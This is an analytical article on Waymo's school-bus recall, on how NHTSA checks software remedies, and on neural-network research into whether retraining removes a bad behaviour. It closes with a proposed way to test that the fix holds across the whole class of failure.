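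Waymo's reply narrows the period in which the incidents happened, which makes the November correction look less effective. If the incidents stopped in March, those after the correction all happened within about 15 school weeks. Since they were a majority of the total, the weekly number fell by 40 percent at most. The improvement per car could be larger if the fleet was growing, but this pattern is still hard to reconcile with a repair that removed most of the problem in November.

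They fit much better with a later repair that held. During the seven weeks of citations in autumn 2025, Waymo received about 1.7 citations a week. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query. Receiving none would be strong evidence of improvement, if buses and police were recording violations as consistently as before. It would not show whether the cars had become better at handling buses or were merely avoiding them, for instance by keeping away from certain streets at certain hours.

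The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the incidents. Koopman expects the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### Who checks that a remedy works?

A US manufacturer that recalls a vehicle has to report the defect to NHTSA, notify the owners and offer a free remedy. Waymo owns all the cars in the school-bus recall and had already updated them, so it had nothing further to do after filing. NHTSA told the Atlanta newspaper that it does not approve new vehicle systems in advance, and it does not approve remedies in advance either. It acknowledged Waymo's work-zone recall while the company was still developing the software. After Waymo installed the software, its cars entered closed lanes again that autumn, as Rivers reported.

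In the school-bus report, Waymo says that it deployed the correction after "successful validation". It doesn't describe the tests or give the number of scenes or the results, and the form has no field for them.

Outside scrutiny mostly comes later, when someone notices that repaired vehicles still fail. With an ordinary car, that person is usually the owner. NHTSA's *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025) lists 63 reports supporting a query into a 2019 recall. The agency opened the query in June 2025 and closed it that December. A robotaxi has no private owner to complain, and sometimes it has no one inside. Cameras on school buses exposed many of these failures, but few other rare situations have cameras in place to record them.

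Once it investigates, the agency can demand a great deal. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it required Waymo to supply:

- the criteria by which the car or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped bus
- every relevant test, with the measures used and the results
- every relevant change to the system since March 2020
- video of each incident, shown alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users
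- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus

A company that fails to answer fully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

The last item on the list matters most for judging the repair because NHTSA needs it to convert the number of violations into a failure rate. If Waymo supplied it, the agency can calculate the number of failures per bus before and after November, but the public cannot. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that says it read the query's opening document, reports that the agency keeps even the total number of incidents confidential. The document lists eight citations from the Austin district, fewer than the 19 violations the district reported in autumn 2025, and the site found no explanation for the difference.

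A hybrid system like Waymo's can easily meet the demand for predictions alongside the video, because it makes explicit forecasts that an engineer can draw on the screen. A purely end-to-end model might not make such forecasts, in which case its developer would have to train extra software to estimate them from the network's internal numbers.

Waymo says it favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The company has a point, since a replaced brake hose stays in the car, whereas later releases had presumably overwritten the November 2025 software long before NHTSA asked whether it was adequate. But these changes are also a reason to check each release.

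### Does retraining remove a bad habit?

Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning is one reason why training on an edge case can fail to fix it. In his view, the approach produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering at the start, but once a system has learned something bad, it can take a lot of work to find out which training data will change it. He says the question is still open.

The school-bus case does not show whether repairs to data-driven systems hold, because Waymo's system is a hybrid, its engineers traced the fault to a particular change within weeks, and human error caused the best-documented later violation. General research on neural networks is more helpful, though very little of it concerns driving.

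The oldest finding is that training a network on a new task can erase what it learned before. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums that involve adding one, then on sums that involve adding two, and it largely lost the ability to do the first set. Both tasks used the same weights, and the second round of training changed them with nothing to preserve the earlier learning. Later studies have repeatedly found the same effect in large language models. In 2023 Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models of one to seven billion parameters on a series of new tasks and found that general knowledge and reasoning declined, more severely in the larger models.

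Engineers have remedies for this. The simplest is to mix old examples in with the new ones. Another, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, adds a penalty for changing the numbers that earlier tasks depended on:

total error = error on the new task + (λ ÷ 2) × sum of *F* × (new value − old value)²

The sum covers every parameter in the network. *F* measures how strongly the old tasks depended on each parameter, and λ sets how much the old tasks count. With this penalty, a single network learned ten Atari games in sequence, though it did not play them as well as ten separate networks did.

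Both remedies protect common behaviour better than rare behaviour. *F* is an average over the old data, so a number that matters in only one scene in 100,000 looks almost unimportant. A million old examples mixed into the training would include about ten such scenes. A developer who repairs the car's response to school buses this way can be fairly confident that the car still keeps its lane, but much less confident that it still brakes for a fallen motorcyclist, unless someone tests for that specifically.

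Fine-tuning can also hide a behaviour without removing it. In 2023 Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks and examined what had changed inside. The old ability was usually still there, suppressed by small changes, and a little further training on a task that used it quickly brought it back. If driving networks behave the same way, a car that has learned to stay behind a school bus could start overtaking it again after a later update, since training on most recordings of slow vehicles rewards overtaking. This could explain what Koopman describes, but nobody has shown it in a driving network.

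Other results count against the conjecture, or at least against its stronger reading. In 2025 Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with imitating examples as ways of teaching a trained model a new task. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same level of skill on the new task, and the amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's outputs from the original ones. Repairing an end-to-end model with reinforcement learning in simulation may therefore do less damage than training it to imitate more recordings.

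To test Koopman's conjecture directly, researchers would need to put the same fault into an end-to-end model and a modular system, repair both, and count the repair attempts and the scenes that newly fail. Until somebody does this, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the side effects of retraining are hard to confine and hardest to notice in rare situations. This also applies to much of a hybrid system like Waymo's, because Waymo trains its learned components together and retraining one behaviour can disturb others.

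### What would show that the whole class is fixed

A developer can easily show that the repaired car handles the recorded failures, because the car trained on those scenes. To show that the repair works more broadly, the developer first has to define the class of failure by what the car should do. NHTSA's request covers any pass of a school bus while the stop arm is out, whatever the reason. Waymo's recall covers only cars that had stopped or were stopping and then drove on because they misjudged the bus. The violation of 12 January falls outside Waymo's narrower definition.

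The developer then needs to test the repair on scenes that weren't used to make it. It could train on buses in Austin and test in Atlanta, and include approaches from a side street, like the one in September 2025. The tests should also include other drivers behaving badly. On 12 January, four other vehicles passed the bus before the waiting Waymo did, and a network influenced by surrounding traffic might also pass, even without input from a remote assistant.

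Some test scenes should require the car not to stop. Koopman points out that drivers don't have to stop for a stop sign folded back against the side of a bus, or for a hand-held one hanging at a crossing guard's side. A car that stops for every bus would pass the tests that require stopping, but it would also stop behind a parked bus and block the street.

On the road, the evidence is a count of how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally. Suppose the cars used to fail at one stopped bus in 500, and the company claims to have made these failures ten times rarer. To support the claim with 95 percent confidence, the fleet would have to meet 15,000 stopped buses without a violation. If each of 3,000 cars met two a week, this would take two and a half weeks. The count should use footage from the cameras on the buses as well as the cars' own records, since a car that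 fails to recognise a bus will not record having met one.

A good result would apply only to the software version tested, so every later release must also pass tests that include the scenes. Such a test might have caught the August 2025 change before cars running it encountered children at bus stops, provided the simulated bus stayed stopped long enough for the software to classify it as blocking the road.
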